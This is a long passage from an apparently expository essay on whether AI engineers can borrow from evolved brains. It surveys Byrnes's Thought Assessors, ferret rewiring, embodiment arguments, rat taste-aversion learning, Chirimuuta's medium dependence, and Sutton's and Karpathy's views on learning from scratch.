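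This is hard to test on newborns. Many psychologists have reported that babies imitate an adult who sticks out their tongue, but babies also stick out their tongues at flashing lights and bursts of music. Testing older babies is a problem too, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds to learn.

### How a fixed circuit could respond to a learned idea

Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist they admire will probably feel ashamed. Shame seems to depend on innate machinery, but the genome can't contain a description of "admired scientist" or specify in advance which cortical neurons will come to represent one. So it is unclear how an inherited reaction could attach to the right idea.

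Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, raised the same puzzle in November 2025. He told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that he could easily see how evolution made certain smells attractive, since a genome can connect smell sensors to dopamine neurons. But there is no such sensor for social approval. Sutskever had considered whether the genome might mark activity at a fixed location in the cortex as important, but he rejected the idea because some children lose half their brain to surgery and still develop all the usual regions in the remaining half.

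Byrnes's answer is a set of circuits he calls *Thought Assessors*, which learn to predict the steering subsystem's reactions. Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. He thinks a circuit in the hypothalamus triggers laughter when there are signs of mild danger and no signs of serious trouble. In a human baby, tickling or peekaboo might be enough to set it off. Marblestone reports that experimenters have found such circuits in tickled rats.

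The Thought Assessor for laughter receives connections from many neurons in the learning subsystem, and its output is a prediction of whether the laughter circuit is about to fire. Early in life the prediction is worthless. But each time the baby laughs, or doesn't, the laughter circuit supplies the correct answer, and the connections can change accordingly. The simplest standard rule for learning of this kind is

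$$\Delta w_i = \eta\,(y-\hat y)\,x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the recent activity of input neuron $i$, $w_i$ is the strength of its connection, $\hat y$ is the prediction, and $y$ is 1 if laughter followed and 0 if it didn't. The constant $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. If a neuron was active just before an unexpected laugh, its connection gets stronger. If it was active when laughter was predicted but didn't come, its connection gets weaker. Over many repetitions, only the neurons that help predict laughter keep their influence.

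As the child grows, the cortex forms more abstract concepts, such as a pun or an awkward silence. The neurons that represent them become available as inputs to the Thought Assessor, which can then predict laughter in situations that the innate circuit could never have recognised. It sends the hypothalamus only this prediction, not the concept of a pun, which the hypothalamus couldn't process. The steering subsystem can use the prediction to produce a laugh or calculate a reward, which affects what the cortex learns next.

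Marblestone uses spiders to explain why such a predictor would generalise. People flinch at small dark things that skitter towards them, and a Thought Assessor could learn to predict the flinch. The cortical neurons that represent "spider" are active when someone sees a spider and when a friend tells them, "There's a spider on your back." A predictor trained on real spiders would therefore also respond to the friend's words, which no innate detector could do.

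Byrnes thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of Thought Assessors. One would predict how rewarding a thought is overall, and others would predict crying, goosebumps or running away.

This scheme could go wrong in at least two ways. A commenter on Byrnes's *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* pointed out that the learner's concepts keep changing, so the Thought Assessors have to keep relearning or they become less accurate. Predictions could also confirm themselves, if predicting a laugh is enough to cause one. The innate circuit would need a way to override the prediction, for instance when tickling starts to hurt.

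Byrnes presents his accounts of human social instincts as examples of the kind of algorithm to look for, and doesn't claim they are complete or accurate. In Foresight Institute's *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, he says he doesn't yet have a good answer for what sort of reward function would produce a desire for revenge or a sense of fairness. So the theory is least developed for the complicated social motives that made the puzzle interesting.

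### Rewards that the brain computes for itself

Songbirds provide better evidence that a brain can generate complicated rewards internally. A young bird listens to an older tutor, remembers the song, and then practises thousands of times. In 2016, Gadagkar and colleagues recorded from dopamine neurons in singing zebra finches while playing distorted sound over some of the syllables. The neurons became less active after a distorted syllable and more active when an expected distortion didn't occur. The birds weren't fed for singing well, so the signal must have depended on a comparison made inside the brain. According to Marblestone, the same circuits suppress these error signals when the bird sings to a mate.

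Byrnes suggests that the bird first learns something like a Thought Assessor for "this matches my tutor's song" and then uses it to train its singing. But he doesn't know what calculations produce the activity of the dopamine neurons involved, and suspects that nobody does. The bird might compare its song with an innate template, or with one it built by listening. Birdsong therefore supports the claim that brains compute elaborate rewards much better than it supports Byrnes's account of how they do it.

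### Cell types and the fly's dopamine neurons

If evolution put most of its species-specific detail into the steering subsystem, that part of the brain should contain an unusual variety of cell types. Marblestone cites a 2023 mouse brain atlas by Fei Chen and colleagues, who measured gene activity in individual cell nuclei from across the brain, grouped the cells into roughly 5,000 types, and mapped where each type occurred. A disproportionate number of the types were in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Marblestone argues that a detailed set of training signals needs many specialised parts, while a learner needs only a generic scaffold and a learning algorithm.

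This pattern has other possible explanations. The hypothalamus and brainstem might need many cell types even if they sent no training signals to the cortex, because they also regulate breathing, hormones and temperature, and run reflexes such as the mouse's escape from birds. Differences in gene activity can also reflect where a cell came from in the embryo, and needn't correspond to differences in computation. A companion atlas from the Allen Institute found that the neuron types in the lower part of the mouse brain were more numerous but also more closely related. Cell-type counts also don't measure wiring, so a cortex with few cell types could still inherit precise connections.

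Experiments on particular circuits are more informative. Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard found neurons in the mouse hypothalamus that help make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact when the mice are reunited. David Anderson's group at Caltech found a different set involved in mating. These studies show that the hypothalamus contains specific social drives, but they don't show that those drives train the cortex as Byrnes proposes.

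The fly is a more direct example of specialised training signals. It has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the mushroom body, the main centre for learned associations in its brain. The theory predicts this variety in the signals going into a learning structure. The mushroom body also seems to need training before it is useful. Its Kenyon cells mix incoming smell signals, and the mixtures differ even between genetically identical flies, so the genome can't have given each cell a fixed meaning. Byrnes thinks the cerebellum's 50 billion granule cells work similarly, with local connections that are random at first. For mammals, he has arguments from theory and genome size, but no direct demonstration.

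### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

The best-known evidence for a flexible cortex comes from Mriganka Sur's group at MIT. Signals from the eyes and ears normally reach the visual and auditory cortex, respectively, through separate parts of the thalamus, a relay station in the brain. In newborn ferrets, whose brains are still immature, the group removed the sound inputs to the auditory thalamus and damaged some of the places where nerve fibres from the eye usually end. Some of those fibres grew into the auditory thalamus, which then relayed visual signals to the auditory cortex.

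When the ferrets were adults, many neurons in the rewired auditory cortex responded to light, and some preferred lines at a particular angle, as neurons in the visual cortex do. In 2000, the group reported that these neurons formed an orderly map of preferred angles, although it was less regular than the map in a normal visual cortex.

A second study that year tested whether the ferrets could use this input to see. The researchers rewired only one hemisphere and taught the animals to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light shown to the normal hemisphere. They then showed a light to the rewired hemisphere. The ferrets went to the light spout, so they apparently experienced the light as something seen. After the researchers removed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals could no longer do this.

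This is strong evidence that the kind of input a region receives affects what it becomes. But the experimenters changed the input without varying the rewards that trained the animals, so the result supports the training-signal view's claim that the learner is flexible but leaves open whether training signals are the main thing evolution supplied. Someone who thinks the cortex repeats one excellent inherited circuit would also expect a piece of cortex to handle input from a new sense.

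The ferrets' maps were irregular, which is a reason to suspect that auditory cortex isn't completely interchangeable with visual cortex. A commenter on Byrnes's essay made a broader case for innate patterning. Maps in the sensory cortex have a regular structure that appears in species separated by as much as 64 million years of evolution. Cortical neurons also respond most strongly to lines at particular angles, even in animals that had no visual experience because experimenters had kept their eyelids shut. The commenter also asked why evolution wouldn't give the cortex a head start on detecting edges, since there have always been edges to see.

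Byrnes replies that he never claimed the cortex was perfectly uniform, and that its regions can differ in layer thickness, learning rate and wiring plan and still learn from scratch. He gives the example of convolutional networks, which are built to detect local patterns anywhere in an image but start with random weights. He also notes that learning can begin before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before it receives useful images. These waves may work as artificial training data, which could explain how neurons come to respond most strongly to certain angles without visual experience.

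These replies are reasonable, but they weaken the contrast with the primitives view. If the genome arranges practice data that prepares the cortex for edges before the eyes open, the animal inherits a form of knowledge about edges, even if we call the process learning. A built-in preference for local patterns is also the sort of thing Zador wants engineers to find. The remaining disagreement is about how much of the useful inheritance is in the learner and how much is in its training signals.

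### Emotions as a value function

Sutskever agrees with part of the training-signal view. In reinforcement learning, a *value function* estimates how well things are going before the final outcome is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece can tell that something went wrong before the game ends. Sutskever suggests that emotions have a similar function in people, and that evolution hard-coded some of it. He remembers reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. This is one case recalled from memory, and the injury may have affected more than emotion.

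Sutskever thinks emotions are useful across many situations because they are simple. Evolution shaped most of them in our mammal ancestors, and they still work fairly well in a very different world, though hunger is a poor guide when food is abundant. The argument is a good one, since a crude signal may keep working in new conditions where a detailed instinct would fail.

But he doesn't think evolved values are the main reason people learn so well. He told Patel that anything a learner can do with a value function it can also do without one, only more slowly. He also points out that people learn mathematics and programming reliably, although both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He thinks this suggests humans have a better learning method, which would make the learner at least as interesting as its training signals.

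### What an engineer could take from it

Marblestone says the signals are specific to each species. Beavers might get a reward for picking up sticks, and young squirrels are attentive to acorns. He thinks this is why squirrels learn to bury nuts and humans learn social deception, even though their learning subsystems have largely the same structure. There is no obvious reason to give a machine a squirrel's interest in acorns, but it may be worth copying the arrangement, in which fairly simple fixed signals train a powerful learner and learned predictors connect those signals to new ideas. If squirrels and humans both use this arrangement, it already works for very different ways of life.

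Engineers already know much of this arrangement. In announcing the end of his *“Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” series*, Byrnes compared the parts that matter for safety to actor-critic reinforcement learning, in which one component chooses actions and another estimates how well they will turn out. The main difference is that his estimate would have many dimensions instead of one. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), he says that the developers of a brain-like system could write any reward function they wanted. He argues that even compassion and a desire for justice come ultimately from the reward function, because learning to predict the world doesn't by itself make a system want anything. He therefore regards the choice of reward function as a serious and unsolved safety problem.

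General intelligence may need very few of the training signals that humans inherit. Byrnes expects a learner to need something like curiosity early in training, and perhaps a tendency to attend to language. He doesn't think it needs human social instincts, because people whose instincts differ greatly can all be highly intelligent. If he is right, the inherited signals matter more for what a machine would pursue than for how capable it could become. Engineers can also write many training signals without studying the hypothalamus. Sutskever says AI companies already have teams that produce new reinforcement-learning environments for their models.

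Marblestone describes one working model of how a simple innate signal can lead to a more abstract concept. In 2012, Ullman, Harari and Dorfman proposed that infants start with a detector for events in which one object makes another move. Their model uses these events to label the likely mover as a hand. Once it can recognise hands, it learns to judge the direction of someone's gaze, using the assumption that people tend to look towards hands. Gaze is a much simpler concept than friendship or shame, and Marblestone accepts that Byrnes's proposals for those are not yet fully worked out as algorithms.

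## The case that evolved brains are fitted to particular bodies and ways of life

Zador's wiring rules and Byrnes's training signals are useful to an engineer only if they still work outside the animal. People who hold the embodied view doubt that most of what a brain computes would work there.

Proponents of embodiment argue that the nervous system, body and environment produce behaviour together. This is a more interesting claim than just that intelligence requires a body, which Hoffmann and Pfeifer (2012) call the trivial meaning of "embodiment". Language models are now an awkward counterexample to that trivial version.

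### Muscles, sensors and delays

A recently dead trout can swim upstream. Water flowing past a rock forms swirls, which bend the fish's body from side to side and push it forward. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* uses the trout to show how much a body can do without any neural activity. At least in that current, a trout doesn't need its brain to work out every movement of its tail, so an engineer who assumed it did would be looking for an unnecessary computation.

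Chiel and Beer (1997) argue in *The brain has a body* that the nervous system and the body evolve and develop together, so each comes to fit the other. Sense organs filter signals before they reach the nervous system, and muscles filter the commands it sends, so the effect of a command depends on the body that receives it. Chiel, Ting and colleagues (2009) report in *The Brain in Its Body* that a single muscle in a cat's hind leg can push the foot in directions up to 180 degrees apart, depending on the forces at the other joints.

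They also describe the sea slug *Aplysia*, which uses the same muscles to swallow food and to reject it. Each time, the slug pushes a grasper forward and then pulls it back. It keeps the grasper closed on the way back when swallowing, and closes it on the way out when rejecting something. During rejection, the muscle that closes the grasper also makes a second muscle better at pushing the grasper forward. Someone who didn't know how the muscles fit together wouldn't learn this from a complete record of the slug's nerve signals.

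The neuroscientist Paul Cisek describes all behaviour as feedback control. A hungry animal eats, eating reduces its hunger, and so it stops. Cisek (2022), in *Evolution of behavioural control from chordates to primates*, argues that the brain's fundamental function is to keep the animal in desirable states by counteracting changes in the world, and not to build up knowledge about it. We can write a very simple loop of this kind as

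$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -g\,k\,\left[x(t-d)-x^*\right]$$

Here $x$ is something the animal controls, such as its distance from a wall, and $x^*$ is the desired value. The nervous system sets $g$, the strength of its response to an error. The muscles and surroundings determine $k$, the effect of that response on $x$. The delay before the response takes effect is $d$.

If an engineer moved this circuit into a body whose muscles pull the other way, $k$ would change sign, and the response that used to correct errors would make them worse. With $gk$ positive, the loop settles at $x^*$ only if the delay $d$ is short enough that $gkd < \pi/2$. If the delay is any longer, the corrections come too late and the animal swings more and more widely. A response strength $g$ that suits a mouse could therefore destabilize an animal with much longer nerves, so we can't tell whether $g$ is a good value by looking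 at the circuit alone.

The best computation can also depend on the action. Cisek (2019), in *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement*, describes two circuits in the vertebrate midbrain, one for approaching prey and one for escaping threats. An animal that sees two prey has to choose one, because heading for their average position would take it between them, but an animal that sees two threats can combine its responses to both to find a clear route. Cisek concludes that the brain has a variety of selection mechanisms that evolved in different circuits, rather than a single "decision-making system".

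Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, had put similar ideas into machines in the 1980s. His robots had layers of simple behaviours, each connecting sensors to motors. One layer avoided obstacles, for example, and another made the robot wander. Brooks said that "the world is its own best model", and his robots had no central map of the room because they could always sense it again.

The best reply to this case is that a new body may require only new settings for an existing circuit. Chiel and colleagues describe a simulation in which a network derived from the swimming circuit of the lamprey, a jawless fish, activates the leg muscles of a walking cat. Engineers have also built a salamander robot that swims and walks using a model based on the lamprey's circuit. Lampreys have no legs, so the circuit pattern worked in bodies very different from the one it came from. The rhythm does not come only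 from the body, since an isolated nervous system can produce movement-like patterns.

This is good evidence that parts of a nervous system can work elsewhere, but swimming and walking are both rhythmic movements, and lampreys and cats inherited their spinal cords from a common ancestor. The lamprey simulations also support the embodied view. When modellers gave the circuit a body and virtual water, the simulated lamprey could turn, roll and swim backwards without any extra neural circuitry. The mechanics of the body and water supplied part of those abilities, and those mechanics wouldn't transfer with the circuit.

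Some proponents of the embodied view think that control of the body eventually gave rise to abstract thought. Cisek suggests that feedback control gradually extended to more abstract interactions, including social ones, in which an animal relies on predictions of how others will respond. *Neuroscience needs evolution* describes a proposal by Justin Fine and Benjamin Hayden that the prefrontal cortex, usually associated with abstract cognition, is an extension of the circuits that control movement. They point to similarities between how the brain selects movements and how it selects abstract goals. If they are right, evolution has already turned a way of controlling limbs into something much more general, and an engineer might be able to do the same. But their proposal is about primates, whose abstract thinking still serves the body, and nobody has shown that the mechanism would be equally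 useful without a body.

### What a rat is ready to learn

Selection has also shaped what animals learn easily, so even a general learner might not adapt equally well to every body. In 1966, the psychologists John Garcia and Robert Koelling let thirsty rats drink flavoured water from a spout, with each lick setting off a flash of light and a click. They then made some of the rats ill, using X-rays or a toxin, and gave others electric shocks.

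Afterwards, the experimenters tested the flavour separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the flavour but not the light and noise, and the rats that had been shocked did the opposite. Both groups had experienced all the cues, so they can't have differed because one group never noticed the flavour or the light.

It makes sense for a rat to associate illness with something it ate, but other animals identify food differently, and their learning differs too. In 1971, Hardy Wilcoxon and colleagues gave rats and quail blue, sour water and then made them ill. The rats learned to avoid the sour taste, while the quail, which rely heavily on sight when feeding, avoided the blue colour even more strongly than the taste. Experience probably doesn't explain the rats' bias, because in 1982 Gemberling and Domjan found that one-day-old rats already associated taste with illness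 and the texture of a surface with shock.

A general rule could still lie beneath these biases. The obvious candidate is the one that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972:

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i\,\beta_j\left(\lambda_j - \sum_k V_k\right)$$

Here $V_i$ is how strongly cue $i$ predicts outcome $j$, and the sum is the total prediction from all the cues present. $\lambda_j$ is the strongest prediction that the outcome can support. $\alpha_i$ depends on how noticeable the cue is, and $\beta_j$ depends on the outcome. The animal learns only when the outcome differs from what it predicted, as in the rule for Byrnes's Thought Assessors.

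This rule can't explain what Garcia and Koelling found. Rats that became ill learned faster about taste than about light, so $\alpha_{\text{taste}}$ must be larger than $\alpha_{\text{light}}$. But rats that received shocks learned faster about light, which requires the opposite. The simplest repair is to replace $\alpha_i\beta_j$ with a separate learning rate $\alpha_{ij}$ for each pairing of cue and outcome. The rate is high for taste with illness and for light with shock, and low for the other two pairs. The error-correcting rule remains the same for every species, and each species' niche determines its rates.

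An effect called blocking gives better support than adding numbers to an equation until it fits, which is not very convincing by itself. If a rat already expects illness after one flavour, it learns less about a second flavour presented with it. An error-correcting rule predicts this, because the illness is no longer a surprise. Experimenters have found blocking in both taste aversion and learning about shock, so the two probably share some machinery.

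The reply therefore seems right about the rule, but this supports the primitives view less than it may appear to. Rats can learn to avoid a poison after one bad meal because they consider so few possible causes. If every sight and sound of the past few hours were an equally good candidate, one meal wouldn't be enough to identify the cause. The error-correcting rule transfers easily, and machine learning already uses rules like it. But much of the rat's learning speed comes from the table of rates, which is useful mainly to something that eats what rats eat.

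### Structure left over from history

In a 1977 essay, the French biologist François Jacob compared evolution to a tinkerer because it has to build on existing parts. Cisek adds that evolution works by altering how animals develop rather than by starting with a defined problem, so most of the mechanisms a sensible engineer would consider were never candidates.

Other structures may have no function of their own. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin argued in 1979 that biologists were too quick to explain every feature of an organism as an adaptation. Their best-known example was the spandrels of St Mark's Basilica in Venice, the tapering spaces between the arches that support a dome. Spandrels are a by-product of resting a dome on rounded arches, though mosaics fill these so neatly that a visitor might think the architect designed the spaces for them. Dale Purves and his colleagues made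 the same kind of claim when they called cortical columns a by-product of how synapses form.

The wiring of the eyes may be partly an accident of history. In Cisek's account, a single light-sensitive patch in our distant ancestors split into two eyes, each connected to the opposite side of the midbrain. Each side of the midbrain activated the muscles on the same side of the body, so a threat on the right made the muscles on the left contract, and the animal turned away. The animal would have turned the same way if each eye had connected to its own side of the midbrain and the nerves had crossed on the way to the muscles. An engineer building this response would need one crossing somewhere, but would have no reason to prefer the one that evolved.

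Newer structures also depend on older ones. *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026) argues that mammals kept and elaborated earlier circuits while adding new ones. On this view, the cortex controls behaviour indirectly, through older motor centres beneath it. A copy of the cortex alone would produce outputs for motor centres it doesn't have.

This history weakens the argument that any cortical wiring shared by bats, whales and people is probably useful for many purposes. Cisek points out that changes early in development tend to disrupt everything that comes later, so early stages are often very similar across species. A feature could therefore persist because it is widely useful or because any mutation that changed it would be too damaging.

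Convergent evolution is better evidence, because two lineages that evolved the same design separately can't have inherited it from their common ancestor. Solé and Seoane give the example of the camera eye, which appears in jellyfish, octopuses and vertebrates. They contrast this with Gould's view that a replay of evolution would produce quite different minds, and suggest that physical and mathematical constraints may leave only a few good solutions.

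By-products of evolution often become useful, as the spandrels did for the mosaic artists. An engineer can test a structure without knowing why it first appeared, by removing it from a model and seeing whether performance gets worse. So the tinkering argument is a good reason to test evolved structures one at a time, but it provides little basis for estimating how many are worth keeping.

### Whether the algorithm is only in the theory

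The arguments so far depend on the brain running algorithms, even if they are peculiar ones. Many philosophers of mind would agree that it does, because they accept *functionalism*, the view that mental capacities depend on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. The philosopher John Haugeland called a related property of formal systems "medium independence". A chess game is the same game whether the pieces are wooden or drawn on a screen. If the brain's computations are also medium independent, engineers can in principle run them on silicon.

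The neuroscientist Romain Brette thinks this picture comes from the habits of theorists. McCulloch and Pitts proved that a network of simple units could implement any logical function, given the right connection weights. In *‘The Brain, In Theory,’ an excerpt*, Brette replies that their result depends on distinguishing parameters, which a modeller can set at will, from variables, which change as the model runs. A heap of transistors could also compute anything if someone wired it correctly, but that doesn't make it a computer. In a real brain, the synapses change too, through biological processes, and no user sets them. Evolution isn't a programmer either, because it has no goal and the genome doesn't encode synaptic weights.

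Brette is right that nobody programs a brain, but transferring a computation from one doesn't require anyone to. The ring attractor equation describes the fly's compass with fixed connection strengths, which is a reasonable approximation if those strengths change much more slowly than the neurons' activity. Experimenters can measure whether they do, so the distinction between fixed strengths and changing activity isn't purely the modeller's invention. Where synapses change as quickly as activity, a modeller can treat their strengths as variables too. The resulting model is more complicated, but an engineer can still run it on a computer.

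In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026), the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta accepts that a computation might be independent of its medium in principle, and asks whether it could feasibly run in a different one. She calls a system *practically medium independent* if it has a formal description that people could feasibly implement in a fundamentally different material, and if that description accounts for everything the system is known to do. For the brain, it only has to account for cognitive functions. Present artificial neural networks are feasible to build but leave out too much, including all the brain's chemical signalling. A description that included every relevant molecule might be complete, but would require far too many resources to run on silicon at the scale of a brain.

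Chirimuuta expects this because she thinks evolution, under pressure to save energy and materials, would have used as many physical properties of living cells as it could. A portable system has to ignore most of those properties, which she thinks would have been too wasteful for brains. For example, if you signal with your arm by only raising or lowering it, each position carries one bit. If you use the whole range of angles and your friend can tell sixteen of them apart, each position carries $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. The same arm then sends four times as much information, but you can no longer transfer your code to something with only two positions, such as a light switch.

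This is a plausible account of why brains use so much chemistry. But brains also have to keep working while their temperature changes and their molecules are replaced, which favours mechanisms that don't depend on every physical detail. In 2004, Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated about 20 million versions of a three-cell circuit that controls part of a crustacean's stomach. Versions with very different properties produced almost the same rhythm, which shows that a circuit's function can tolerate large differences in its parts. The result doesn't show that the medium is irrelevant, because all the versions modelled the same kind of neuron. Chirimuuta herself cites a highly simplified model of the cortex that did surprisingly well compared with a more detailed one.

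Functionalists have two further answers. Gualtiero Piccinini argues that the success of artificial networks as models of vision shows that neural computation is medium independent. Zoe Drayson argues that computation is by definition implementing a formal system, so the brain's chemistry is no objection to functionalism. Chirimuuta replies that a useful model which omits most of the brain doesn't prove that the brain implements a formal system. Even if it does, she says, this is little help if implementing the same system in another medium needs a data centre the size of Asia.

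Chirimuuta's argument is stronger than Drayson's, because a definition can't establish what is feasible. Piccinini's evidence is more useful to an engineer, who would accept a partial model that worked. Chirimuuta's second condition requires all of the brain's cognitive capacities at once, and someone who wants to borrow one computation doesn't need them all. She also accepts that some of the brain's principles for using resources efficiently may work in other materials, and that artificial networks may have an "alien" intelligence of their own. She concludes that *human-like* general intelligence, which she takes to include consciousness and understanding, isn't feasible on digital hardware. A machine could lack both and still learn to solve a wide range of unfamiliar problems.

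### Evidence against the strong and weak claims

The embodied view therefore includes a strong claim, that nobody can extract a working algorithm from a brain, and a weak one, that people can extract algorithms but will find them narrow. Brette and Chirimuuta mostly give reasons for the strong claim, though Chirimuuta applies it to the brain's capacities as a whole. Coevolution with the body, biased learning and tinkering mostly support the weak claim.

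A clear case of extraction would refute the strong claim as a general rule. Somebody would have to take a description from an animal's nervous system, run it in another medium, and correctly predict behaviour that they hadn't used to build the model. The lamprey circuit already comes close enough to make the strong claim implausible for small circuits. For whole brains, the best test would be a simulated animal that could do everything the living one does. *Breaking the jar* says the adult fruit fly is probably closest to this, because researchers have mapped the connections in both its brain and its nerve cord. If simulated flies kept failing until modellers added molecular detail that is hard to simulate, that would be good evidence for Chirimuuta's position.

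The weak claim needs a different test. To count against it, an extracted circuit would have to help with tasks unlike those the animal faced, in a machine with a different body or none, and outperform a similar circuit without the evolved structure. The second circuit is needed for comparison because almost any flexible network can learn a new task with enough training. Using a lamprey's rhythm to drive a cat's legs doesn't meet this standard, since the task is still locomotion. The weak claim would gain support if evolved circuits had a clear advantage on tasks from the animal's own niche and steadily lost it as the tasks became less familiar.

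## The case that general learning methods make the brain's history unnecessary

People who hold the general-learning view expect a machine with a good learning method, enough data and enough computing power to find whatever circuits it needs, so they don't need to settle whether evolved circuits are narrow. They usually cite *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that can exploit more computing power have beaten methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.

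### Chess, Go, speech and vision

The program that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves, while most computer-chess researchers had been trying to use human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, search also beat methods based on human understanding in Go, this time combined with self-play, in which a program learns by playing against itself. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical models beat programs that contained knowledge about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Computer vision researchers used to write programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes, but have since replaced them with networks that learn what to look for.

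Sutton argues that computing keeps getting cheaper, but researchers plan as if the amount available to them will stay the same. If it did, building in knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. Building in knowledge does help at first, but the system later stops improving and is overtaken by one based on search or learning.

Cheaper computing can't be the whole explanation. Suppose a circuit copied from an animal cuts the computing a system needs by a factor of ten. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months, a rival without the circuit will match the system's present performance after $1.5\times\log_2 10\approx 5$ years. But the system with the circuit gets the cheaper computing too, so it should still be ahead. It loses its lead only if the circuit stops it from using the extra power well. Sutton claims that built-in knowledge tends to have this effect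 because it makes methods more complicated, and his four cases support him, though they are weaker evidence about evolved circuits.

Most of the built-in knowledge in those cases came from people's ideas about chess or speech, or from what Sutton calls "how we think we think". Edge detection is a partial exception, because neuroscientists had found neurons in the visual cortex that respond to lines and edges. Sutton also wants engineers to build in "meta-methods" that let a machine discover things for itself, and a learning rule taken from a brain could be one of those. His argument counts more strongly against copying specific wiring. The fly's compass, for example, has a built-in assumption that directions form a circle, and Sutton lists space among the things a machine should be left to learn about.

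### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton is not sure that large language models support the bitter lesson, even though they improve so much with more data and computing power. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, he said that these models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He also said that they have no goal, so ordinary use provides no feedback on whether their answers are right. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If that happens, language models would be another example of a method that relies on human knowledge losing to a general one.

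A year later, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he called them both a positive and a negative example of the bitter lesson. Training on the internet let them scale enormously, but the internet is finite and much smaller than the world. Their weights also stop changing once training ends, whereas an animal keeps learning.

Sutton's complaint about goals applies better to the first stage of training than to the later ones. Companies now also train language models by reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems. When Patel brought this up, Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. He replied that mathematics is closer to planning with known rules, while in the physical world a machine has to learn what its actions will do. That difference is real, but it supports a narrower claim than that language models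 have no goals.

Sutton would rather start from an animal. He told Patel that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence, and that language is only a small veneer on top. Zador says nearly the same about mice, but he emphasises the animal's innate structure, while Sutton emphasises how it learns, by prediction and by trial and error. Sutton says that no animal learns from examples of correct behaviour the way language models do, because nobody can show a squirrel how to twitch its muscles.

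Even the best-known critic of built-in knowledge thinks animals have a learning method worth reusing, though he treats it as inspiration and does not require a machine to behave like an animal.

In July 2026, Sutton and Javed, his former student, founded a company called Oak Lab to build machines that never stop learning. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* quotes Sutton calling current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". One obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*: when a network learns from a new example, the changes to its weights can destroy what it already knew. Sutton's first remedy is to give every weight its own speed of learning:

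$$\Delta w_i = -\alpha_i\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_i}$$

Here $E$ is the network's error on the new example, and the derivative measures how much the error would grow if weight $w_i$ increased slightly. The step size $\alpha_i$ sets how far that weight moves. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only a small part of the network. The rats that readily associated taste with illness also had different learning rates for different connections, but they seem to have inherited those rates, while Sutton's network would have to learn its step sizes from experience.

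Sutton's second remedy is continual backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation starts with random weights, which become less varied during training. The continual version keeps adding a few units with new random weights, and further training tests whether they are useful. He is therefore using a small version of evolution's variation and selection while ignoring most of what evolution produced.

Richard Sutton admits that he can't yet build the full design. In a July 2026 talk, he said he thinks general AI may take another 5, 10 or even 20 years, according to a Chinese news report (Hu, 2026, *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton*). He also described three-dimensional space and the laws of physics as details of one particular world, and said a machine should discover them from its own actions, observations and rewards.

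### Animals and ghosts

After listening to Sutton's interview with Patel, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, doubted that animals are good examples of learning from scratch. His *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) uses newborn zebras to make the same point Zador makes with colts. A zebra that began by moving its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learner does, wouldn't get far. Karpathy thinks much of what people call learning in animals is maturation, and the rest is an adjustment to something powerful that was already there.

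Artificial networks also need a starting point, which engineers get from internet text instead of by re-running evolution. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training a language model, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Karpathy calls this stage "our crappy evolution". Reinforcement learning can then build on the result. Karpathy says that engineers are summoning ghosts and not building animals, because these systems start by imitating human documents.

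Evolution resembles pretraining in several ways. Both take a lot of time and resources, and both happen before the individual has any experience of its own. Many individuals then share the result. Zebras inherit similar genomes, and every copy of a model starts with the same weights. Both also make later learning practical. Reinforcement learning can reward a correct proof only if the system sometimes produces one, and a network with random weights would almost never do so.

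The comparison of pretraining to evolution fails because the two pass on different things. Karpathy writes that DNA encodes a powerful starting state for the billions of parameters in an animal's brain, but DNA can do this only indirectly. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, about 2,600 times as much as the human genome. Pretraining sets all those weights directly, whereas the genome has room only for rules that build a learner, a limit known as the genomic bottleneck.

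*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* instead compares the genome to the program an engineer writes, learning during a lifetime to the training run, and the adult's way of thinking to the trained network. Pretraining would then be more like a childhood spent reading, and evolution would correspond to engineers designing the transformer. This comparison fits the genome's small size much better, because a training program is also short. It fits zebras less well, because they can run before they have had much time to learn.

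Pretraining seems to do part of what childhood and evolution each do for a person. It gives the network knowledge, and it also produces a limited kind of learner. A pretrained model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, without any change to its weights.

Pretraining also corrects the model at every word, while natural selection depends mostly on whether an animal survived and reproduced. The model can imitate examples of intelligent behaviour, which were not available to evolution.

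In an interview quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Karpathy said he was very hesitant to take inspiration from brains, because engineers aren't running the process that made them. Yet in his essay he says that language models still lack several powerful ideas that engineers could adapt from animals, and he suggests looking at curiosity, fun and culture. These views are consistent if he means that engineers should borrow from animals' motives and social lives but not from the wiring of their brains.

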